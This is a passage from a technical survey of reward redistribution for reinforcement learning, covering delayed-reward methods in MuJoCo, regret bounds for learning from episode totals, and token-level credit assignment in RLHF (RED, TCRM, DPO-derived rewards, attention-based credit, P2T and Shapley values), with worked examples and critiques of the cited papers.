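In the key-and-door problem, however, every value of $x$ fits the data equally well, because the state at the door contains an exact copy of the earlier choice. Given the copy, the choice carries no further information about the reward, and vice versa. Such copies violate faithfulness, so the example doesn't contradict the proposition, but it shows that the assumptions exclude some simple problems. Text generation has the same difficulty, because every prefix contains an exact copy of the earlier tokens.

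### Tests on simulated robots

Researchers mainly test these methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In most of the tasks, a simulated robot has to move forward as fast as it can. The environment normally gives a reward at every step, but they withhold these rewards and give the agent their sum at the end of the episode, which can last 1,000 steps.

Gangwani and colleagues trained an agent on two of these tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm, and gave it the accumulated reward only every $k$ steps. Its performance fell steadily as $k$ grew, and it learned nothing useful when the whole reward came at the end.

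| Method | Runs per task | Reported result with the whole reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| IRCR | 5 | Learned fastest in every task, ahead of SAC on the delayed reward, an imitation method and a Transformer trained to predict the return |
| RRD | 30 | Generally ahead of IRCR and RUDDER in speed and final performance |
| Diaster | 5 | Faster than RRD and IRCR in most of seven tasks, slightly behind both in HumanoidStandup; ahead of RUDDER in all seven |
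| GRD | 5 | Ahead of earlier methods, according to its authors |

The papers present these results as learning curves, so it is hard to say exactly how large the differences are. Each new method beats the previous ones in its own paper, where its authors ran or chose the comparisons. RRD has the best support, with 30 runs per task. Ren and colleagues also ran IRCR with both its own training settings and the ones they used for RRD, and neither version matched RRD overall.

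One GRD test used Ant, a four-legged robot whose state has 111 variables, of which only about the first 27 carry information. Noise in the other variables cannot affect a policy that ignores them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to the unused variables.

These tasks suit the methods unusually well. The experimenters built the return by summing rewards for single steps, so a set of per-step rewards that fits it exactly must exist. The hidden rewards also come without delay, since they depend mainly on how far the robot moves at each step. Ren and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both show that their proxy rewards rise with forward movement at the same step, so the methods come close to recovering the rewards that were summed.

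Recovering hidden rewards does not remove a delay that is part of the task. If the environment gave no reward for the key and 10 at the door, a method that recovered the hidden rewards perfectly would still leave the agent with a delayed reward. The MuJoCo results therefore provide little evidence about such problems.

Training also departs from the theory of return-equivalence, because RRD fits undiscounted totals but its agent then maximises proxy rewards with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for 37 per cent of its value. Discounting does little harm if the proxy is close to the original rewards, which SAC normally discounts in the same way. But it could change which policy is best if the proxy matches the totals and assigns the rewards to different steps.

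Ren and colleagues also ran tests on four Atari games where the whole score came at the end of each episode. Episodes of Pong can exceed 20,000 steps, which makes sampling more useful. Over five runs per game, RRD did best in three games. IRCR did better in Road Runner, and they think this may be because IRCR doesn't have to learn a reward function from images.

### How many episodes are enough?

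Efroni and colleagues give guarantees for learning from episode totals. They assume a finite number of states $S$ and actions $A$, episodes of fixed length $H$, and a random reward between 0 and 1 at each step whose average depends only on the state and action. After each episode, the agent sees the state-action pairs it visited and the sum of the rewards, but not the individual rewards.

They measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best policy over $N$ episodes. Their bounds, without constants and logarithms and for $SA\ge H$, are:

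| The agent knows the transition probabilities | How it explores | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chooses the policy with the highest plausible value | $SAH\sqrt N$ |
| Yes | Adds random noise to the estimated rewards | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt N$ |
| No | Adds noise, plus a bonus for rarely visited pairs | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt N$ |

In every case the regret grows with $\sqrt N$, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. The rule with the best bound requires solving a problem that is computationally hard in general. Adding noise avoids this, because the agent only has to find the best policy for one set of rewards at a time.

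When the agent sees every reward, the best possible bound is about $H\sqrt{SAN}$. The bound for learning from totals without knowing the transitions is larger by a factor of $S^{3/2}A\sqrt H$, which is 200 with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps. The actual difference between seeing every reward and seeing only totals may be much smaller, since these are upper bounds, and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether better ones exist.

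The guarantees hold even if the rewards have no unique solution. The agent chooses a policy by its predicted total, and in the key-and-door problem the predicted totals are the same for every value of $x$. If the data leave a policy's total uncertain, the exploration rule eventually makes the agent try that policy. The agent also plans over all later rewards, so it does not need $x$ to be 5.

An agent could instead skip the proxy and use the policy gradient, which needs only each episode's total reward. Efroni and colleagues point out that the number of episodes this requires can grow exponentially with $H$ when exploration is difficult. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would solve the problem.

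They also expected their results to extend to feedback that is a more complex function of the episode. According to Ren and colleagues, *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji et al., 2021) extended the theory to a logistic model. A logistic model turns a score $z$ for the episode into a probability of success, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. This suits feedback that is either success or failure, because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a sum can keep rising as more good steps are added.

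### When no sum fits

If the reward depends on a combination of actions and the state does not record the earlier actions, a sum of per-step rewards may rank the choices wrongly. Suppose an agent makes two binary choices, with a proxy reward that scores each choice separately, and all four combinations are equally common in the stored episodes.

| First choice, second choice | True return | Best fit by a sum |
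|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 1, 0 | −8 | −2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0, 0 | 6 | 0 |

The average return is 2. Choosing 1 first lowers it by 1, and choosing 0 first raises it by 1. Choosing 1 second raises it by 3, and choosing 0 second lowers it by 3. Adding these effects gives the last column. The sum is higher for (0, 1), which is worth 0, than for (1, 1), which is worth 10. Uniform redistribution leads to the same error.

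Every prediction is off by 6, and more episodes don't reduce the error. A logistic model would not help either. The better first choice is the one that matches the second choice. But in a sum, the better first choice doesn't depend on the second, and applying an increasing function to the sum, as a logistic model does, doesn't change that.

Recording the first choice in the state solves the problem, because the reward for the second choice can then depend on the first. A compensation reward, as in RUDDER, also restores the correct totals by adding or subtracting 6 at the end, but this helps only an agent that adds up later rewards.

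Frequent refitting can also help. Suppose the agent makes its two choices independently and picks 1 as its second choice with probability $q$. A sum fitted to fresh episodes from this policy gives a first choice of 1 a reward $24q-14$ higher than a first choice of 0, which is exactly the true difference in expected return under the current policy. At $q=0.5$ the difference is −2, which is why the fit gives 0 the higher reward. The same fit gives 1 a reward 6 higher than 0 as the second choice, so an agent that changes its policy in small steps mainly raises $q$. Once $q$ passes about 0.58, the refitted sum gives 1 the higher reward as the first choice too, and the agent moves towards (1, 1). An agent that fully optimises the original fit ends at (0, 1) instead. Including stored episodes from old policies in the refit slows this correction.

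A more detailed state can let too many proxy rewards fit the returns. If the state contains the complete history, as a text prefix does, some proxy reward can fit any set of returns exactly, but so can others, including one that leaves the whole return on the last token.

### Other ways to narrow the choice

One response is to let the reward for a step depend on earlier steps. Gangwani and colleagues describe a method by Liu and colleagues (2019) that uses a Transformer as the reward function. At each step, the Transformer takes the episode so far as input, and training fits the sum of its outputs to the return. This reward can represent combinations even when the state omits them, but it is no longer Markov.

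More frequent feedback also helps. Tang and colleagues (2024) study bagged rewards, where the agent receives one total for each stretch of steps, called a bag. Dividing a 1,000-step episode into bags of 50 gives the agent 20 totals instead of one, and the proxy can no longer move reward from one bag to another. But if two choices within the same bag interact, a simple sum of per-step rewards still fails to capture the interaction.

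*Latent Reward* (2024) uses a language model's knowledge of the task. Its method, LaRe, replaces the single reward number with several interpretable measures of performance and leaves out information irrelevant to the reward. For a walking robot, these might be forward speed and energy use. Fitting the returns from a few relevant measures leaves fewer ways to match them by accident than fitting them from the full state. But if the language model omits a measure that matters, fitting the others cannot recover it.

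*Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) models the rewards of similar steps as correlated, so evidence about one step also informs the estimates for similar steps, even those the agent has rarely visited. The estimates depend on a good measure of similarity. For example, two nearly identical states, one with the key and one without, should not receive similar rewards for opening the door.

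AREL and TAR² split a team's return over agents as well as time steps. A team of 5 agents with 1,000 steps has 5,000 shares to determine from one return, so even more sets of shares can fit the data. Even when the shares add up to the team's return, an agent that maximises only its own shares can hurt the team, because an action can raise that agent's share by 2 while lowering the team's total by 1. Giving every agent the same reward avoids this conflict but does not show which agent helped. Gangwani and colleagues did this with IRCR in a task where several rovers had to reach a target together. In tests that required between one and four rovers per target, the team learned faster and reached more targets than it did with the original sparse reward.

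## Scoring unfinished responses to obtain token rewards

RUDDER has to train a network to predict the return before it can divide that return among time steps. In RLHF, developers already have a reward model that scores text, and *RED*, by Jiahui Li and colleagues, reuses it. *RED* scores the response after each token and gives that token the change in score as its reward. This is RUDDER's difference rule with the reward model in place of the return predictor. How well it works depends on how well the score of an unfinished response predicts the final score.

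### How RED divides a score

Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_{\le t}$ be the response cut off after token $t$. The reward for that token is

$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

For the first token, the second term is the score of the prompt with no response, $R(x,\varnothing)$. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

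| Response so far | Prefix score | Reward for the newest token |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.5 | |
| It | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| It is | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| It is Canberra | 1.7 | +1.1 |
| It is Canberra (with the end-of-sequence token) | 2.0 | +0.3 |

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, which leaves the original score minus the bare prompt's score, $R(x,y)-R(x,\varnothing)$, or 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the model answers "It is Sydney" and gets a final score of −1.0, its total is −1.5. The two answers are 3.0 apart before and after redistribution, because the bare prompt has the same score whatever the response. Subtracting this score doesn't change which response is best, and with a KL penalty it doesn't change the optimal policy either.

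Li and colleagues suggest that this leftover score helps training by giving it an optimistic or pessimistic start, depending on the prompt. To test this, they added the prompt's score back, divided equally among the tokens. The average reward score on test questions fell from 3.475 to 2.772. But on the training questions the two versions scored almost the same (3.345 and 3.339), so the evidence that the leftover improves learning is weak.

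A mixing parameter $\beta_c$ sets how much of the score RED redistributes. Each token receives $\beta_c$ times its redistributed reward, and the last token also receives $1-\beta_c$ times the original score. With $\beta_c=0.5$, the four tokens in the example receive −0.05, 0.10, 0.55 and 1.15. Li and colleagues used $\beta_c=1$ in most experiments and 0.5 for summarization with their two newer base models.

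The method adds little computation. A reward model is usually a language model with a small output layer that converts its internal representation of the last token into a score. The representation at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over the finished response produces the representations needed to score every prefix. RED applies the existing output layer at every position. It trains no probe or other additional model, although Zhang writes that it trains a linear probe on the reward model's hidden states.

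### The prefix score as a potential

The redistributed rewards are Markov, because the state in text generation already contains every earlier token. Li and colleagues describe them as non-Markov because each one depends on the previous prefix as well as the current one.

RED is ordinary potential-based shaping in which the potential of an unfinished response is its prefix score and the potential of a finished response is zero. In the example, the end-of-sequence token receives the original reward of 2.0 minus the previous potential of 1.7, which is 0.3. The RED paper's appendix also treats the rewards as shaping with a potential that depends only on the state, which is inconsistent with calling them non-Markov.

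The same appendix proves that shaping leaves every token's advantage unchanged, and concludes that training converges faster. That doesn't follow, because redistribution can help only by improving the estimates of those advantages.

In PPO, the estimates depend on the critic. The prefix score serves as an initial guess for the critic, as potentials do in Q-learning, so the critic has to learn only the difference between that score and the expected final score. RED therefore makes the critic's learning easier if prefix scores are close to expected final scores, and harder if they are not.

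A head start could matter a lot in these experiments. Li and colleagues set PPO's $\lambda$ to 0.95, so the final score has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. Almost all other information about the outcome has to reach that token's advantage through the critic.

They also tested REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which has no critic. It sampled four responses to each prompt and compared the reward of each with the average of the others. If RLOO adds up all the token rewards in a response, redistribution has no effect, because it shifts the total for every response to a prompt by the same amount, the prompt's score, which cancels out in the comparison. RED can help RLOO only if RLOO uses the token rewards separately.

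### Experiments with RED

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the open models LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from the Nectar dataset, summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and give helpful but harmless answers to prompts from SafeRLHF.

They measured results mainly by the average reward-model score on test prompts and by GPT-4's comparisons of each model's output with that of the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. They name no separate scoring model, so the scores appear to come from the same reward model that supplied the reward in training. The table gives the results for PPO on the first two tasks, with GPT-4's comparisons shown as percentages of wins and losses.

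| Task and base model | Score, PPO | Score, PPO with RED | GPT-4 wins–losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins–losses, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 33.5–31.5 | 59.5–20.5 |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 38.0–25.5 | 44.5–31.5 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 28.5–22.0 | 33.5–28.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 56.5–41.5 | 65.5–32.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 79.0–19.5 | 78.5–21.5 |
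| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 61.5–30.5 | 67.0–23.0 |

The reward score rose in all six cases, but the margin of wins over losses in GPT-4's judgments grew substantially in only three: from 2 to 39 points for questions with LLaMA, from 15 to 33 for summaries with LLaMA, and from 31 to 44 for summaries with Qwen2.5. In the other three cases, the margin hardly changed. For questions with LLaMA3, for example, the reward score rose by 1.66 while the margin went from 12.5 to 13 points.

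GPT-4 also directly compared outputs with and without RED. RED won more often than it lost in all eleven comparisons, by 2 to 20.5 percentage points. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 prompts per comparison. With that many prompts, the margins of 2 to 8 points for summarization could be due to chance, but the larger margins for question answering are unlikely to be.

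In a small human study, participants also selected RED's outputs more often than PPO's. Twenty participants each answered ten questions per dataset and could select more than one of three outputs. They selected RED's output 42 per cent of the time for question answering, compared with 23.5 per cent for PPO's, and 46.5 per cent of the time for summaries, compared with 36.5 per cent for PPO's.

Adding RED to RLOO raised the reward score for question answering from −0.079 to 0.253 on test prompts but lowered it from 1.264 to 0.298 on training prompts. For summaries, the test score barely changed, from 0.202 to 0.205.

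The SafeRLHF task uses one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. RED redistributes both scores. When PPO adjusted the balance between them during training, RED improved both scores with LLaMA and LLaMA3. With a fixed balance, the results were mixed. RED made PPO on LLaMA3 safer but less helpful, with a helpfulness score below that of the supervised model. It made RLOO on LLaMA more helpful, but the share of safe responses fell from 44 to 37 per cent.

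On Nectar, RED also moved the policy further from the reference model, and higher rewards generally came with larger KL divergence. Part of the gain may therefore come from changing the policy more in the same number of steps. A comparison at equal KL divergence would help separate this effect from better credit assignment.

### What does the score of half a response mean?

A reward model's training loss compares the scores of two complete responses, so it does not directly constrain the model's output at earlier tokens. Li and colleagues say that a reward model "naturally provides cumulative evaluations at each timestep", but this training gives little reason to expect that.

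*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured how well seven ordinary reward models score unfinished text. Each model scored the first halves of two responses to the same prompt, one of which people or an AI judge had preferred. The preferred response got the higher score 48 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With the complete responses, it did so 84 to 94 per cent of the time.

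The scores also jumped from token to token. For the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change in score between neighbouring tokens was 9.18, so under RED's rule a typical token would receive a reward of about +3 or −3, mostly unrelated to how good the token was.

The optimal redistribution requires the expected final score if the current policy continues the text. Even a reward model that gives sensible scores to prefixes might score them as complete answers instead. "It is" would be a poor complete answer to the question about Australia, but it is a good beginning.

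Inaccurate prefix scores do limited harm if the learner adds up later rewards. Suppose the score of "It is" were −3 instead of 0.6. From the next token onward, the rewards would add up to 5 for "Canberra" and 2 for "Sydney", still a difference of 3. But the token "is" would receive a reward of −3.4. PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 gives less weight to the later rewards that offset that penalty, so it would discourage the token until the critic had learned to correct the error.

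This may explain how RED can work with poor prefix scores. In another test on Nectar, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, with a standard deviation up to that of the rewards, and subtracted the total noise from the last reward. RED still outperformed PPO with the undivided score. However, independent noise averages out over many responses, unlike the error of a reward model that always marks down a certain phrase.

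They also showed token rewards to 20 annotators, who judged 97 per cent of the sequences reasonable. The annotators looked only at the most important words and had no other division of the reward to compare it with, so they could not have detected most of the errors that Nikulkov's measurements suggest.

### Training the reward model on prefixes

Nikulkov's remedy, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains the score of every prefix to predict the score of the finished response. It keeps the usual loss on preference pairs and adds two terms for each response:

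$$L_{\text{look}}=\sum_{t<T}\bigl(R(x,y_{\le t})-\operatorname{sg}[R(x,y)]\bigr)^2$$

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{t\le T}\bigl(R(x,y_{\le t-1})-\operatorname{sg}[R(x,y_{\le t})]\bigr)^2$$

Here $T$ is the last token, and $\operatorname{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a fixed target. The first term pulls each prefix score towards the final score, as in Monte Carlo learning of a value function. The second pulls it towards the next prefix score, as in temporal difference learning. As with RUDDER's return predictor, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average final score given the text so far. Nikulkov weighted the first term by 0.01 and the second by 0.1.

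He argues that fixed targets protect the accuracy of final scores, but his tests of the first term don't support this. At a weight of 1.0, accuracy on complete responses was 72.8 per cent with fixed targets and 83.8 per cent without them. At the weight he used, the choice made almost no difference.

He trained reward models of several sizes on a public set of preference pairs and tested them on the 10 per cent he had held out. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the models ranked correctly.

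| Base model | Standard, half | TCRM, half | Standard, complete | TCRM, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |

The first half of a response therefore contains much of the information needed to predict the preference, but the standard models weren't trained to use it on unfinished responses. The advantage carries over to other data, though it shrinks. On a different preference dataset, the Llama model ranked 71.1 per cent of half-responses correctly, compared with 50.7 per cent for the standard model.

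In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The TCRM score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as the later numbers are correct. The standard model's score fluctuates throughout.

The prefix scores still only approximate the expected final score. High prefix scores tend to underestimate the final score. The end-of-sequence token also often causes a large jump in the score, because until then the response could still add an error or a correction. The scores average over continuations in the training data, which may differ from those the current policy would generate.

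On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, a TCRM model trained on mathematics scored 44.9 out of 100. The best model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. TCRM trained on general preference data scored 23.7, so a model that scores prefixes usefully in one domain may not do so in another.

### Coherent scores in PPO

Nikulkov used TCRM both to score finished responses and as PPO's critic, rather than giving the policy the changes in prefix score as rewards. In the simplest version, the critic stayed frozen. He used no discount and set $\lambda=1$, so each token's advantage was the final score minus the prefix score just before that token. RED's rewards from that token onward add up to the same number. The frozen version is therefore equivalent to RED with coherent prefix scores, no critic and equal weight on all later rewards.

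On Llama 3.1 8B, the frozen version used less peak GPU memory than ordinary PPO (54.8 gigabytes instead of 75.1) and took less time per step (54.1 seconds instead of 66.4). The two methods' responses to held-out prompts received comparable scores from a separate reward model that was not used as a training objective.

Another version trained a small set of additional weights for the critic. Gemini 3 Pro judged its responses better than ordinary PPO's for 33.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts and worse for 34.3 per cent. This version saved the same amount of memory but no time, so the AI judge's evidence of equal quality doesn't apply directly to the faster, frozen version.

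Surprisingly, RED reports large gains with ordinary reward models, while TCRM reports no gain in quality despite much better prefix scores. The baselines may explain part of this difference. With Nikulkov's setting of $\lambda=1$, ordinary PPO already passes the full final score back to every token. With $\lambda=0.95$, it depends much more on its critic, so redistribution could help more. Neither paper tests this explanation.

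### Token rewards from a DPO-trained policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that the resulting token probabilities contain an implicit reward for each token. If the trained policy is optimal for a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, then

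$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal value in the problem with the penalty, and is zero after the last token. This is again shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. If the only reward is the final score, the token rewards add up to $R(x,y)-V^*(x)$, so the total differs from the score by an amount that depends only on the prompt, as in RED.

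The RED paper also argues that DPO can implicitly perform any redistribution. Its derivation treats a normalizing term at each token as if it depended only on the prompt. The term also depends on the response tokens so far, so it does not cancel when DPO compares two different responses.

In practice, DPO trains on a limited number of pairs, and its policy is only approximately optimal. Rafailov and colleagues and *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) note that the token rewards are only as good as the training data. Rafailov and colleagues' direct evidence for credit assignment is a set of examples. In one, they put the wrong salary and position level into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The token rewards of a DPO-trained model singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere.

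In Nikulkov's tests, reward models trained with a DPO-type objective ranked 74 to 80 per cent of half-responses correctly. They were far more accurate on these than the standard models and, at the smallest sizes, more accurate than TCRM. On complete responses, they were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the standard models. The token rewards may therefore divide the score sensibly but add up to a less reliable total.

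*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) used these token rewards for reinforcement learning. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization, first trains a policy with DPO, then runs PPO with that policy's log-probability ratios as token rewards. The method outperformed PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of responses to user requests, and matched PPO's performance with one-eighth of the data.

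If DPO had found the exact optimum, the second stage could not improve the policy at the same penalty strength, because the policy would already maximize the objective. Any benefit must come from correcting an imperfect policy, for example by training on new responses outside the original pairs. Unlike RED, the method needs an additional round of training to obtain its token rewards.

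## Dividing a score by attention, Shapley values and other attribution rules

Prefix scores divide a reward in the order the model wrote the text. Attribution methods start from the finished response and measure how much its score depended on each part. Researchers first used these methods to explain neural network outputs. When they are used to assign token rewards, an early token's share can depend on text the model wrote later, a drawback that *RED*'s score differences avoid.

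### Attention weights as shares

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, builds the representation at each position from a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights, called attention weights, are positive and add up to 1, so they look like ready-made shares for dividing a score.

Ferret and colleagues used attention weights in SECRET (2019), a method for ordinary reinforcement learning. According to *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, SECRET trains a second model to predict the sign of the reward, then uses that model's attention weights to provide extra rewards when an agent learns a new task.

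*Dense Reward for Free*, by Alex Chan and colleagues, removes the need for a second model by using the attention weights that the reward model in RLHF already computes when it scores a response. The method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the last layer's weights at the position where the reward model produces its score. It averages them over the layer's attention heads (parallel sets of weights) and rescales them so that the weights on the response tokens sum to 1.

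Let $r$ be the score of the response, $\alpha_i$ the weight on token $i$, and $T$ the last token. In the first version of ABC, token $i$ receives $\alpha_i r$, and the last token also receives the original score. The version for practical use mixes the two with a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r_i=\beta\,\alpha_i\,r+(1-\beta)\,r\,\mathbb{1}[i=T]$$

The last factor is 1 for the final token and 0 for all others. Suppose a response has a score of 2.0 and four tokens with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. With $\beta=0.5$, the tokens receive 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3, which add up to 2.0.

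Because attention weights are positive, every share has the same sign as the score. If a response contains a good argument but a mistake makes its score negative, ABC penalises both. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that such a response will often have a score near zero, which limits the harm.

### The invariance proof for ABC

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC preserves the optimal policy because it is potential-based shaping. Their potential is the part of the score that the tokens have received so far:

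$$\Phi(s_t)=r\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i$$

The shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, which here is the prefix. But $r$ and the attention weights depend on the finished response. The prefix "It is" can lead to "Canberra" with a score of 2.0 or to "Sydney" with a score of −1.0, so it has no single potential.

The paper tries to avoid this by defining $r$ as the score of the response that the current policy would write from that prefix. If the model always picks its most likely token, $r$ is a single number. But the potential then depends on the policy, while the theorem compares all policies under the same potential. If the model writes any other token, the expected ending also changes, and the difference in potential no longer equals $\alpha_i r$.

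The conclusion still holds without a discount, for a simpler reason. In the mixed version, the shares add up to $r$ for every response, so every policy keeps its expected return for any $\beta$, including $\beta=1$, which the paper's argument excludes. The first version repeats the error that Grześ described, because the finished response has a potential of $r$ instead of zero. The total is then $2r$, which halves the effective strength of any KL penalty. The experiments avoided this problem by keeping the totals constant.

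Equal totals do not guarantee that PPO moves towards the best policy, because ABC is not a causal redistribution. A later token can change the rewards of earlier ones. Suppose a model has written the first half of a response and can choose between two endings:

| Ending | Total score | Attention on the first half | Reward for the first half | Reward for the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
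| D | 4 | 25% | 1 | 3 |

When the model chooses the ending, the remaining reward is 1 for C and 3 for D, so the update favours the worse response. No baseline or discount setting corrects this, but mixing in the original score does, because the last token then receives part of the full total. In this example, C has the higher remaining reward for any $\beta$ below 0.75.

### Experiments with ABC

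Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored them. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts. A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered single requests, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. The table shows the average reward during training with 95 per cent confidence intervals. "Equal shares" means every token received the same part of the score.

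| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Single requests | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

The evidence is strongest for film reviews, where ABC reached ordinary PPO's best average reward in fewer than half as many steps. Replacing the reward model's attention weights with the policy's removed most of the benefit, so the reward model's weights seem to contain useful information in this task. ABC also earned more reward than PPO at almost every distance from the reference model.

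For summaries, the confidence intervals overlap. For single requests, equal shares achieved about 86 per cent of ABC's improvement over PPO without using any information about which tokens mattered. ABC's responses beat PPO's 69 per cent of the time under AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic judge, but the paper doesn't compare ABC with equal shares this way.

Another test suggests why equal shares can help. Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to have between 20 and 160 tokens. As the reviews became longer, ordinary PPO became unstable and often lost a good policy it had found, while ABC and equal shares remained stable. With PPO's $\lambda$ at 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has almost no weight in a token's advantage, while equal shares spread over those 100 tokens have a combined weight of about 0.2. So spreading the score can give the outcome more weight in the advantages of early tokens,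 even if the division is arbitrary.

### Replacing one token at a time

A more direct way to test whether a token mattered is to remove it and score the text again. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a process reward model, which scores each step of a worked solution. Its method, Process-to-Token (P2T), defines a token's influence as the step's original score minus its score with the token replaced by a neutral padding token.

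Scoring every replacement separately would take 500 evaluations for a 500-token step. P2T estimates all the influences from one forward and one backward pass through the reward model:

$$I_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R^{\top}\,(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

Here $R$ is the step's score, $e_i$ is the reward model's vector for token $i$, and $e_\varnothing$ is its vector for the padding token. The formula multiplies the slope of the score at the actual text by the full distance from the token's vector to the padding token's vector. This form of sensitivity analysis can greatly understate a token's influence where the score has levelled off.

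P2T then gives each token the score of its step, $R_s$, plus a bonus that depends on the size of its influence:

$$r_i=R_s+\eta\,w_i\,R_s,\qquad w_i=\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j|I_j|}$$

The sum covers the tokens of the same step, and $\eta$ is 0.5 by default. The method adds this reward to the token's GRPO advantage.

P2T gives a step of $n$ tokens rewards that add up to $(n+\eta)R_s$, in addition to the reward for a correct answer. It therefore does not redistribute a return in the sense of the theorem, and the guarantee about optimal policies doesn't apply.

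Wu and colleagues report that training with GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven mathematics benchmarks from 27.3 to 48.0 per cent, and that adding P2T raised it to 53.8 per cent. Part of the gain from P2T comes from the process reward model, which GRPO alone does not use. When every token simply received the score of its step, accuracy was 50.6 per cent, so dividing the score within steps accounts for the other 3.2 points.

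The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in the rewards. In a 40-token step, the average bonus is only 1.25 per cent of the step's score. The results include no spread over training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 3.2 points would reappear in a second run.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of neutral substitute and process reward model. Using the end-of-turn token instead of the padding token as the neutral substitute lowered accuracy to 50.3 per cent, slightly below the version that did not divide scores within steps. With the weakest of three process reward models, the full method reached 50.0 per cent.

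Using the sign of a token's influence did not help. Suppose a step has a score of 0.6 and three tokens with influences of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1. P2T ignores the sign and gives them rewards of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, so the token that lowered the score gets more than one that raised it. A signed version would give the second token 0.50, but it reached only 52.6 per cent in the experiments. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms may not balance within a step. Another possible explanation is that P2T works mainly by making larger updates at influential tokens and does little to identify which tokens were good.

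### Shapley values

Removing one part at a time fails when two parts are redundant. If a response states the correct answer twice, and either statement alone would earn a score of 1, removing one of them leaves the score at 1. Each statement would get an influence of zero, although together they earned the whole score.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players, solves this problem. It adds the parts in every possible order, records how much each part raises the score when added, and averages each part's gains. In the example, each statement comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

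Let $P$ be the set of all $N$ parts and $v(S)$ the score of a text that contains only the parts in the set $S$. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

Suppose a film review has two segments, "The plot drags" and "but the acting is superb". An empty review scores 0, the plot segment alone scores −2, the acting segment alone scores 3, and the full review scores 2.

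| Order | Gain from the plot segment | Gain from the acting segment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot first | −2 | +4 | 2 |
| Acting first | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1.5 | +3.5 | 2 |

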